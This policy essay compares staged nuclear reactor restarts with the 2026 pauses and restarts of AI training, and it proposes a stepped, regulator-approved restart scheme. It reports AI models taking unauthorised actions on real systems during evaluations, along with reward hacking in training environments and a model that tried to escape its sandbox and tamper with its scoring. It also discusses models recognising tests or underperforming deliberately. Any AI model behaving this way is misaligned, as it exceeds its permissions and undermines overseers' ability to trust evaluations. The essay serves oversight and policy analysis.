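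Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to relying on safety cases at all. He considers a version in which outside auditors can halt development if they are not convinced by a company's argument for deploying a model. He thinks this might stop development too late and does not address other dangers, such as the theft of a company's research. OpenAI's plan partly answers the first objection because it applies during training.

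His other main objection, which is harder to answer, is that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on loose judgements while under pressure to continue, and might approve dangerous work. The engineers at Watts Bar 2 could calculate how much reactivity the control rods should remove and then measure it. OpenAI can count how often a model misbehaves in a test, but has no comparable theory for predicting how it will behave outside the test.

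### Anthropic's partial restart

On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations in another organisation's environment. Five days later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another incident from its own tests. Anthropic had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for this work.

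Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its internal ones. For several weeks, it also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (sets of tasks together with the software that runs and scores them). Anthropic told Axios that it wanted time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

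It then resumed the work by category. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the position on August 31:

- Anthropic's own cybersecurity evaluations were running again, with stronger sandboxes for high-risk work and software that blocks suspicious actions before they take effect.
- Outside evaluations had resumed under a set of practices that Anthropic asked its partners to follow, including a check of the sandbox before each evaluation.
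- Most reinforcement learning had resumed, with similar monitoring in the higher-risk environments.
- Some high-risk environments remained paused until a person could review them, and others until Anthropic had improved the monitoring software.

Sorting the work by risk keeps a dangerous exercise from holding up a harmless one. It depends on putting each environment in the right category, and Anthropic had already had trouble with a similar job that spring, when its staff were creating environments faster than its systems could check them. Some let a model get a high score by cheating instead of doing the task properly, which is known as reward hacking. In February, Anthropic had noticed signs of this in a model called Mythos Preview, discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier saved copy.

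In April the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month, but training continued. During the freeze it found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using. It wrote a specification that every environment had to meet, and each repaired environment had to pass a new review before another training run could use it. The specification is the closest that either company came to an acceptance criterion, because an environment either meets it or goes back for repair.

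Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training too long. TVA's engineers also changed some failed results to passes at Watts Bar 2, but they recorded the reasons. Anthropic says it is tightening its rules for dismissing warnings.

To see how much bad environments matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments where models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its sandbox, attack other systems and tamper with its own scoring. The same model before this training, and several that Anthropic had already released, misbehaved less. This supports the decision to repair environments before using them again. It doesn't show that repairs are enough, because Anthropic chose the 80 environments for being bad and does not think cheating in training was the only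 cause of the incidents.

In a September follow-up, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not detected misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour involved, including a task with no permitted solution. The company also planned an independent review by METR, but most training had resumed before it announced the review.

### The pause pledge Anthropic removed

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages severe risks, and removed its commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It reasoned that a pause by one developer might do little good if the others carried on. Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments.

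The argument about competitors is reasonable, and Anthropic did pause some training a few months later, though no pledge required it to. But when a company makes a promise in advance, outsiders know what should trigger a pause and can object if the company keeps training. The 2026 pauses depended on what Anthropic's managers thought at the time. EDF could not have dropped the 25% hold point at Flamanville 3 on the grounds that other countries' regulators had no such rule.

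### A delay without an incident

On November 30, Anthropic announced that it would begin pretraining its next frontier model in January instead of November. Pretraining is the first phase of training, before reinforcement learning. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the delay of at least six weeks did not follow a safety or security incident. Anthropic had raised the standards it wanted to meet before training. It was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

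Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public 11 days earlier, so its managers were accepting "costly delays" soon after taking on new investors.

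Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still thinks that stopping AI development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable" (KTVU, *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). But he wants a law that would let regulators block training as well as release if the risks were unacceptable, which would create something like a regulatory hold point. In the meantime, Anthropic and several other developers have signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump to police themselves, and Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

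OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. In it, OpenAI argues that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The company said its September pause had come at "a real competitive cost", and that it had not known whether other developers were following comparable standards. For the first threshold, it wants the main test to be whether people can still monitor the model reliably. A week earlier, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for developers to agree on the monitoring improvements needed at each threshold, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

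OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *pᵢ* to the piece of text that actually comes next, then over *n* pieces

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right).$$

A model that always gave the correct next piece of text a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and a better model would score lower. Pachocki accepts that different developers' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published values, because they come from its internal code. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the thresholds or what governments would do.

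### The restarts compared with Darlington

The three AI restarts of 2026 compare with the 2024 restart of Darlington 1 like this:

| | Darlington 1 | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, October | Anthropic, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | OPG and the regulator's staff agreed a list for each hold point beforehand | OpenAI's new security and monitoring rules, without published ranges for test results | OpenAI's own judgement that its repairs and controls were sufficient | Anthropic's new monitoring, with human review for some environments |
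| Evidence | OPG's test file, plus the regulator's inspections and staff assessment | Smaller training runs, evaluations and security tests | Attempts by AI agents to break out, followed by repairs | Checks of evaluation records, sandboxes and environments |
| Approval | An official of the regulator | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Publication | Signed and dated letters with few test details | A post four days after the largest run restarted | An announcement 22 days after the restart | A post describing what had resumed, without exact dates |
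| Time | 203 days from first request to last staff assessment, about 16 with a request pending | Two weeks for most of the affected training, and until August 28 for the largest run | 11 days | Several weeks, with some environments still paused on August 31 |

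## What the reactor cases have in common, and a training restart built on it

In five of the six reactor cases, the operator or the regulator divided the rise to full power into steps and required tests before the next one. At Chernobyl 4, Soviet officials put the reactor into service with a safety test still to do. The cases compare like this:

| Reactor | Steps | Who approved them | Evidence required | What went wrong |
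|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watts Bar 2, 2015–16 | 30, 50, 75, 90 and 100% power | The plant manager, after the NRC had granted the licence | Test results, reviewed by the operator's own group | Steam leaks, a failed valve and a transformer fire; engineers changed some criteria after a miss |
| Flamanville 3, 2024–25 | First criticality, 25% and 80% | An official of the French regulator | Test results, uncorrected deviations and the opinion of internal reviewers | Many operating errors and long stops for repairs |
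| Darlington 1, 3 and 4, 2022–26 | Fuel loading, leaving guaranteed shutdown, 1% and 35% | An official of the Canadian regulator | Completed tests, working procedures and trained staff | Nothing serious in the published letters, which give few test details |
| Three Mile Island 1, 1985–86 | Low power, then 40, 48, 75, 88 and 100% | NRC staff, after a vote by the commissioners | Test results, and conditions on managers and training | Before the restart, staff had cheated in examinations and falsified leak tests at unit 2 |
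| Seabrook and Shoreham, 1985–90 | Up to 5%, then full power | The NRC | Low-power tests, then an acceptable emergency plan | Seabrook's crew ignored a limit that required a trip; Shoreham closed without ever passing 5% |
| Chernobyl 4, 1983–86 | Start-up tests, then commercial service | Soviet officials | A turbine test that staff had not completed | The reactor exploded during a later attempt at the test |

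Six rules follow from these cases, and Darlington comes closest to having all of them. The other reactors mostly show why the rules are needed, often through what happened when one was missing.

### The rules behind the steps

An operator should write down the range of results it expects before it runs a test, because engineers can explain almost any number once they have seen it. If the range has to change later, the operator should record the original range and the reason for the change, as TVA did at Watts Bar 2.

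Tests of the core's physics should have both an upper and a lower limit. If a control rod bank must measure within 15% of a predicted 1,000 pcm, it fails at 1,200 pcm as well as at 820, even though a stronger bank shuts the reactor down more effectively. A fault that pulls the stronger bank out of the core adds more reactivity than the accident studies assumed. The high reading is also evidence of an error in the core calculations, which engineers use to predict the reactor's behaviour at higher power. One limit is enough when the purpose is to protect equipment and not to test a theory, as with the 19.7 amperes for the control rod drives at Watts Bar 2.

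Results at one level should count as evidence only for the next level. In the example of the fuel's peaking factor, a measurement at 50% power justified going to 75% but not to 100%. The same rule applies when power is lowered. The Chernobyl crew ran the turbine test far below the lowest power at which anyone had measured the effect of steam on reactivity.

The operator has to test a system before taking a step that depends on it. Staff had not done this for the emergency power supply at Chernobyl 4 or the valve that stuck at Seabrook. Regulators can allow exceptions if the operator justifies them and accepts a deadline, as EDF did for the vessel lid at Flamanville 3.

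A named official outside the AI company should approve each step of the restart. TVA stopped on its own several times at Watts Bar 2, but an outsider is still useful when a result is odd but breaks no limit. Naming one person also avoids the kind of confusion over responsibility that arose at Seabrook.

The regulator also has to check the organisation. Core tests could not reveal the operating errors at Flamanville 3, and crews at Three Mile Island 2 had manipulated some of the tests. So inspectors need to read original records, watch some of the work and find out how the company responds to bad news.

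### A stepped restart for AI training

The following scheme illustrates how these rules could work for AI. No government, developer or researcher appears to have proposed it, and its numbers are made up.

Suppose a law has halted frontier training, and a government agency must decide how training resumes. No American agency has that job. The accord AI executives signed with President Trump in September 2026 relies mainly on voluntary measures, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

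The largest training run before the halt used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer first trains a new model at that level, then doubles the compute three times. On a cluster that performs 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second, the runs would take this long:

| Training compute | Time on the cluster |
|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 14 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 29 days |
| 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 58 days |
| 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 116 days |

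Repeating the old level is useful because the developer's staff, security and training methods will probably have changed during the halt, and a better method can produce a more capable model from the same compute. Three Mile Island 1's operator restarted it near zero power even though the reactor had run commercially for years before its shutdown.

The steps require a lot of compute. The first three runs together use 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 88% as much as the last one. A developer could recover some of the cost by selling the smaller models, much as a reactor operator sells electricity at 50% power. It could instead train a single model and pause at each level, but it would have to put a copy through reinforcement learning at each pause, because a model without that phase behaves differently from a finished one.

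Larger steps would waste less. If each run uses *r* times as much compute as the one before, then over many steps the earlier runs add up to about

$$\frac{1}{r-1}$$

of the last run. That is 100% for doublings, 50% for threefold steps and 20% for sixfold steps. Google DeepMind planned in 2024 to re-evaluate its models whenever training compute rose sixfold, or after three months of fine-tuning, as Albergotti (2024), in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, reports. Starting from 5 × 10²⁶, the sixfold rule would next require an evaluation at 3 × 10²⁷. Doubling gives the agency two earlier chances to discover that the developer's predictions are wrong.

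### What the developer files

Before each run, the developer sends the agency:

- a predicted score and range for every evaluation, with the earlier results and the method behind the prediction;
- the exact version of each evaluation, including how many attempts the model gets and which tools it may use;
- a description of the sandbox and monitoring, listing each known defect, why the run can go ahead despite it and when staff will fix it;
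- every incident since the last step, and every warning that staff dismissed as a false alarm;
- the names of the people who can stop the run.

A developer could pass easily by predicting a score between 10 and 90%, so the agency has to accept the range before training begins, as the Canadian regulator does for a few important criteria. A developer could also aim for the predicted score, for example by stopping work on a skill once the model reaches it. To make this harder, outside evaluators keep some tasks the developer has never seen and examine the original test records.

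The evaluators need some protection from the developer too. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between today's evaluators and the companies they assess, with no uniform rules and possible conflicts of interest. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which would bar developers from owning the organisations that evaluate them or making payment depend on the findings. In this illustration, the agency chooses the evaluators and pays them from a fee charged to all developers.

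### A model that does better than predicted

One evaluation contains 400 tasks in which the model tries to break into simulated computer networks. The model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP solved 32% of them. The developer predicts that the new model, from the 10²⁷ FLOP run, will solve 40%, plus or minus 5 points, but it solves 52%.

The official holds the next step because the prediction failed, even though the developer might call the result a success. In a hacking test, a better score also means a more dangerous model. The agency would apply the same rule to a mathematics test, since an unexpected jump in that score would also mean the developer does not understand how extra compute affects its model.

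Agency staff first ask whether chance could explain the result. For a true success rate *p* and *n* tasks, the standard error of the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.40 \times 0.60}{400}} \approx 2.4\ \text{points}.$$

The developer's range extends about two standard errors either side of the prediction, so the score would fall outside it about one time in 25 even if the prediction were correct. A score of 52% is almost five standard errors from the prediction, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation. If the evaluation had only 100 tasks, the score would fall outside the same range about three times in ten with a correct prediction.

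False alarms become more likely with more tests. With 20 independent evaluations of 400 tasks, at least one would miss its range more than half the time even if every prediction was right. After a narrow miss, the agency could ask for a repeat with fresh tasks, as TVA repeated its rod drops. For less important tests, it could use review criteria, as TVA did, so that a miss required only a written explanation.

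Staff then look for ordinary mistakes, such as some test tasks leaking into the training data, a fault in the scoring software, or the model having had more attempts than the developer assumed. If the model scores about 52% again on unseen tasks, the improvement is real and the forecasting method is wrong.

The size of the error affects the next step. Suppose security testers have shown that the sandbox and monitoring can contain models scoring up to 60%. The developer had expected 8 more points from each doubling, but the model gained 20:

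| Training compute | Original forecast | Revised forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 32%, measured | 32%, measured |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 40% | 52%, measured |
| 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 48% | 72% |
| 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 56% | none yet |

On the original forecast, the safeguards would be adequate up to 4 × 10²⁷. The new forecast puts the next model 12 points above the highest level at which the safeguards have been tested. A curve that flattens as scores approach 100% gives almost the same result, 71%. But the current model, at 52%, is still within the limit, so a rule based only on today's score would let the developer continue.

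The developer has two good options. It can strengthen the safeguards and have testers try them against more capable attackers. Or it can propose testing its new method on a smaller step, perhaps to 1.2 × 10²⁷, where the revised forecast is about 57%.

The official would also hold the step if the model had scored 28%. A low score on a hacking test is reassuring only if the developer can explain it, because the training might have gone wrong or the model might be deliberately performing badly.

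### Who releases the step, and what release permits

An employee of the developer writes a report arguing against the run, as OpenAI's guidelines already require. The outside evaluators add their findings, agency staff write an assessment, and one official signs the decision. The official publishes each predicted range, the actual score and any change to a criterion, which is far more than the Canadian letters disclose, but leaves out details that would help an attacker.

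Release permits one training run, up to 10²⁷ FLOP in this example, inside the sandbox described in the file. Software stops the run if it exceeds that limit by more than 5%, much as operators set a reactor's automatic trip a little above the plateau. The developer needs separate permission to sell the model or use it to help build the next one. It also has to apply again before giving the model access to the live internet, even if the compute stays the same, because the same level of compute can carry very different risks, as the same power level did at Chernobyl.

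The approval lapses if staff find a serious new problem, as it could at Flamanville 3. Inspectors read a sample of the monitoring logs and interview employees without their managers present. They can recommend a hold even when every score is within range, because a company that hides incidents could also be hiding test results.

If the agency took ten days to review each complete file, about as long as the French regulator took at 25% and 80%, four approvals would add 40 days to 217 days of training. At Darlington 1's average of about four days, they would add 16. The agency could save time by reading a draft of the file during the previous run.

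### Robinson's call for layers of protection

Several people have already argued that AI companies should learn from nuclear power. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and explained why in *The Atlantic*. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports his view that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and that this no longer works as its models become more capable. Robinson wants layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, improving its monitoring and working more with outside testers.

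According to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*, Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI model launches and led the drafting of the company's Preparedness Framework. His main concern is the organisation, and careful planning would presumably include testing safeguards before relying on them. The reports of his essay mention no filed predictions, no limit on the size of a step and no official who must approve each one. A hold point could be one of his layers, but it would not replace the others.

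He also warns that models are getting better at recognising tests and may behave differently in real use. This is a serious problem for the illustration above. A two-sided range might reveal a model that suddenly starts hiding its ability, but if successive models each hid the same share of their ability, their scores would still rise smoothly and match every prediction.

### Victor and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

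In the Los Angeles Times, David Victor, a professor of public policy at the University of California, San Diego, recommends a different nuclear practice. After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear companies realised that one bad operator could destroy public confidence in all of them, so they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which experts from each company inspect the others' plants. Victor credits INPO with nearly five decades of improvement in safety and economic performance, and says it became the model for a worldwide system. He discloses that he sits on INPO's advisory board.

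He would start with a few large AI developers in the United States and expand later. He suggests paying independent engineers to do the reviews, because companies would hesitate to lend key employees to a rival or reveal their secrets. He thinks the embedded evaluators that Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed would do a similar job but would not be independent enough.

INPO is a strong example of checks on an organisation. Reviewers who work at other plants know what good practice looks like, and they can pass on warnings like the one from Davis-Besse that never reached the crews at Three Mile Island. But INPO does not release reactors from hold points. Victor separates learning about risks, which he considers INPO's role, from imposing binding rules and penalties. A developer could take part in similar peer review and still decide alone when to double its training compute.

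INPO may also be hard for AI developers to copy. American utilities mostly had regional monopolies in 1979, so they could help another plant without losing customers, whereas AI developers compete directly. In KPBS's *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?*, Victor says that nearly all successful self-regulation has happened with a government ready to step in, and he worries that the American government is not making a credible threat to do so. Training a new frontier model involves the risks of both inventing and operating a technology, and he says that nuclear experience fits the operating risks better.

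### Examiners inside the companies

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned American policy document from November 2026, goes further towards government control. It is separate from the framework that Senator Maria Cantwell released in October, which MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes as requiring independent audits before developers release a model.

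The November document proposes a common hazard scale, modelled on the US Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and on biosafety levels for laboratories. Federal agencies would have six months to publish the levels and the safeguards each requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and agencies would test them against real incidents. Federal examiners would work inside the leading developers with full access to models and facilities, and review safeguards while developers were building the models. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks in AI for high-risk military and intelligence work could face penalties for the harm.

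This would provide better checks on the organisation than the voluntary accord. The hazard levels could also serve as steps, with stronger safeguards at each one. However, the document does not require an examiner to approve the next training run or the developer to predict its result. A hazard scale classifies existing models, but before a restart the agency has to decide which safeguards are enough for a model that nobody has trained yet, so it also needs a forecast.

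GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from September 2026, recommends continuous assessments by evaluators inside companies, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear procedure for escalating concerns. The evaluators would examine, at a minimum, how a company monitors its AI agents, how it restricts them, and whether its models are aligned. On the timetable in the illustration, a developer that did not have to wait for approval could finish two runs and most of a third before the first quarterly report, so the escalation procedure would matter more than the report.

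Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove. Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer, and the proposal concerns the loss of control that could result. The proposal comes closest to filing a prediction, because the developer must commit to a claim that could turn out to be false. But a claim such as "this model will not evade our monitoring" does not include a prediction of how capable the next model will be.

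### Permission before training

Embedded evaluators can report a problem, but a hold point also needs someone with the power to refuse permission to proceed. Amodei's outline for a law, published on November 30, 2026, includes that power. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), the law would require risk assessments before companies train advanced models, let the government block models it considers unsafe, and make companies meet safety thresholds before advancing further. It might also make them wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.

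An earlier draft bill from Anthropic is much weaker on this point. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the Department of Commerce would need an order from a federal judge to halt a model. To get one, it would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. The bipartisan Frontier Act also sets a high threshold, since the commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

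A score of 52% instead of 40% would probably not meet either test, because it shows that the developer's prediction was wrong, not that a disaster is near. At a reactor hold point, the operator has to show that it is ready to continue, whereas under these bills the government has to show that the developer should stop. Developers have a reasonable interest in a high bar, because an official who can refuse on weak grounds could needlessly damage a company. Predictions filed in advance would also help, since both sides would know what result would justify a hold.

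Another bill, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would cover every run in the illustration because it applies above 10²⁶ operations. But it makes government testing a condition of deployment, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, so a model could cause harm during training, before the government had tested it.

The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar includes an actual halt and restart. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that developers would suspend advanced work until regulators had set safety requirements. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) explains that they would then need government authorisation to develop qualifying models. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, so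 developers could never take some steps, however good their evidence. It was still in committee in the autumn, and Sanders plans to revive it when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

These proposals contain the six reactor rules to different degrees. A dash means that the proposal, as published or reported, does not specify the rule:

| Proposal | Predictions filed beforehand | Two-sided range | Evidence only for the next step | No deferred tests | Outside official releases the step | Checks on the organisation |
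|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson | — | — | — | Partly | — | Yes |
| Victor | — | — | — | — | — | Yes |
| November 2026 framework | — | — | Partly, through hazard levels | Partly | — | Yes |
| GovAI | — | — | — | — | — | Yes |
| Apollo Research | Partly, as safety claims | — | — | — | — | Partly |
| Amodei's outline | — | — | Partly, through thresholds | Yes | Partly, as a power to block | Yes |
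| Sanders–Casar bill | — | — | — | Partly | Yes | Partly |

None of them appears to require a developer to predict a score and then stop if the model does unexpectedly well. Most are designed to find out whether a model is dangerous. Reactor tests also check whether the people in charge understand what they have built, and those people can fail that check even when everything seems to be running smoothly. The missing rule would be easiest to add to the risk assessment that Amodei wants before training, since a developer could include its predicted scores and ranges there.

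## Where AI training differs from a reactor

People who compare AI with nuclear technology usually have weapons in mind. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw on nuclear precedents, and treats the analogy as one between AI and nuclear weapons. Critics of the analogy often focus on weapons too. According to a September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, which Minval published in Russian, nuclear materials are much easier to track than the components of AI, and states built nuclear weapons, whereas private companies build AI and move faster than governments can regulate them.

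The objection about private companies is weak against start-up testing, because private companies also run reactors and a regulator can hold one at 25% power without a treaty. The objection about tracking is more serious. Training also differs from a reactor in several ways unrelated to weapons.

### Forecasting what a model will be able to do

Reactor engineers calculate a core's properties before start-up, and they know from earlier reactors how far such calculations usually miss. AI developers have one forecast of this kind. A language model's average prediction error, called the loss, tends to fall smoothly as training compute *C* grows, roughly as

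$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}.$$

*E* is the error that would remain however much compute was used. Developers find *A* and *α* by fitting the curve to small training runs. If *α* is 0.05, for example, each doubling of compute removes about 3.4% of the error above *E*. The forecast works only if the data and training method stay much the same.

An agency deciding on the next run needs to know something else, such as whether the model can break into a computer network. Suppose that this takes 20 steps in a row, and that the model completes each with the same probability *s*. Its chance of finishing the whole task is *s*²⁰:

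| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 94.5% | 32% |
| 95.5% | 40% |
| 96.8% | 52% |

In the worked restart, the developer predicts a task score of 40% and measures 52%, which means it misjudged the success rate on each step by only 1.3 percentage points. To predict the task score within five points, it would need to know the success rate on each step within about 0.6 of a point, and the loss curve does not provide that rate. Real tasks are also messier, because some steps are harder than others and a model can recover from a mistake.

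Developers could improve their forecasts by scoring the steps of a task as well as the complete task, since success on a step changes more gradually. They could also build a record by predicting the results of many small runs and counting how many predictions were wrong. Nuclear developers do something similar with new designs. Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors* notes that the licensing case for a full-power reactor may depend on validated computer models, and that an operating prototype can supply data the models cannot. The American start-up Valar Atomics spent a week at Los Alamos National Laboratory testing ten critical configurations of another core before it ran its Ward 250 test reactor, according to POWER's *Valar Atomic’s Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical* (2026).

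An agency can allow for poor forecasts by requiring smaller steps. Suppose security testers have shown that the safeguards can contain models up to a certain score, and the current model is *m* points below it. The developer expects the score to rise by *g* points with each doubling of compute, with a standard error of *σ*. To stay within the limit even if the gain is two standard errors above the forecast, the number of doublings *d* must satisfy

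$$d \le \frac{m}{g + 2\sigma}.$$

| Points below the limit | Expected gain per doubling | Standard error | Largest increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 8 | 2 | 5 times |
| 28 | 8 | 10 | 2 times |
| 8 | 20 | 2 | 1.26 times |
| 8 | 20 | 10 | 1.15 times |

With 28 points of room, the less reliable forecast cuts the permitted increase from fivefold to twofold. The calculation fails if the developer underestimates its error, which is likely while it has few past forecasts to check. It also assumes that the score rises steadily. An ability that first appears at a larger scale could make the forecast wrong, much as some reactor faults appear only at high steam flow.

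### Turning down the power, and recalling a model

Power is a rate that an operator can lower within minutes, but training compute is a running total. If a cluster performs *F* operations a second, the total after time *T* is

$$C = \int_0^T F\,dt.$$

Switching off the cluster stops the total from growing, but the model is as capable as before.

A reactor also changes cumulatively, because longer-lived fission products build up in the fuel and an operator can't reverse that by lowering the power. The AI equivalent of power is how many copies of a model a developer runs and which tools they have, and the developer can cut both within minutes. The developer can also go back to an earlier saved copy, as Anthropic did when it discarded three days of training in February 2026. A bad training step is therefore reversible as long as every copy stays under the developer's control.

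AI models are easier to steal than nuclear fuel. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, and a thief with a connection of 10 gigabits a second could copy it in under three minutes. A fuel assembly for a large pressurised water reactor weighs more than half a tonne, and used fuel is dangerous to approach without shielding. Digi24's *Norocul se poate epuiza*, a Romanian account of a *Foreign Affairs* essay, also contrasts nuclear materials, which inspectors can account for, with AI models, which people can copy, transfer and adapt. After a theft, a regulator could stop the developer by withdrawing approval, but not the people who hold the stolen copy.

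Developers can slow the theft of a model by limiting how fast data can leave the network around it. At 100 kilobytes a second, copying 200 gigabytes takes 23 days, which gives staff time to notice. An employee who can remove a storage drive would get around this limit, so physical security has to be good as well.

A stepped restart slightly increases the risk of theft because it produces more models to steal. If each of four models has an independent 2% chance of being stolen, the chance that at least one is stolen is nearly 8%. But the early models would be the least capable, and the developer could delete them once it no longer needed them for comparison.

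AI companies also deliberately give up some control over their models. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* contrasts the US military's effort to keep nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control with an AI business model that relies on rapid, widespread distribution. ChatGPT gained a million users in days and 100 million in months (Klyman and Piliero, *AI and the A-bomb*, 2024). A company can still withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights it has published. An agency should therefore require security tests before training begins, and set a stricter standard for publishing weights than for training.

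### Tests that a model can recognise

A reactor core behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it, but a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual, as David Robinson warned when he left OpenAI.

The effect on the evidence can be large. Suppose a model recognises a share *q* of its tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves at a rate *r* when it does not recognise the test. Evaluators will then see misbehaviour at a rate of (1 − *q*)*r*. If they run *n* independent tests and see none, they can say with about 95% confidence only that

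$$r \le \frac{3}{n(1-q)}.$$

For 1,000 clean tests, this gives:

| Share of tests the model recognises | Misbehaviour the clean result cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| None | up to 0.3% |
| 50% | up to 0.6% |
| 90% | up to 3% |
| 99% | up to 30% |

If a model recognises half of the 1,000 tests as tests, the uncertainty only doubles, but if it recognises 99% of them, they provide no more evidence than ten tests it doesn't recognise. Astra's clean result in OpenAI's simulation of the Hugging Face attack is also weaker evidence because Astra may have recognised the simulation as a test.

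Estimating *q* is also difficult. Evaluators can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but the model might recognise a test without mentioning it, so this method can underestimate *q*.

Tests of ability can underestimate a model. A model that solves 52% of hacking tasks has shown that it can solve them, provided that the scoring is sound and the tasks are new to it, but one that solves 28% might be able to do better. Evaluators should therefore treat a score on a dangerous skill as a minimum, and leave a margin above it when they decide whether the safeguards are strong enough.

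Nuclear regulators have some experience with this problem. Reactor staff know when they are being inspected, so inspectors also make unannounced visits and check original records. AI evaluators could build tests from a model's real tasks, using the same files and tools, and compare the results with monitoring logs from normal use. These methods would still miss a model that waits for a rare opportunity, so the sandbox has to be strong enough to hold a model that is trying to escape, whatever its test results.

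### Whether compute is the right quantity to raise

Training compute does not determine danger as directly as reactor power determines heat, partly because training methods keep improving. Suppose the compute needed for a given result halves every 12 months, and researchers keep refining their methods in small experiments during an 18-month halt. Each operation then achieves

$$2^{18/12} \approx 2.8$$

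times as much as before. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be equivalent to about 1.4 × 10²⁷ with the old methods, so a developer that thought it was repeating the old level would already have taken a large step. To reproduce the old level, it would have to start at about 1.8 × 10²⁶.

A model's ability can also rise after training. If it has a 10% chance of breaking into a system on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The user pays for the extra running time, but the training compute stays the same.

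Reactor licences limit temperatures, pressures and control rod positions as well as power, and at Chernobyl low power was itself part of the danger. An approval for AI training could likewise limit compute, the training method, the tools and the number of copies that may run at once. Compute would still be the most convenient measure for deciding who has to apply, because a developer knows it before training and an inspector can check it against the number of chips and the hours they run. A compute threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, but nuclear rules have the same weakness. Käte Hamburger Kolleg's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* argues that states and experts had to negotiate the boundary between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology, because it was not inherent in the technology.

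AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* recommends sector-specific rules, arguing that a nuclear framework raises false expectations and distracts from practical measures. Such rules make sense for medical or financial products, but they would not have applied when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, because no hospital or bank had yet bought the model.

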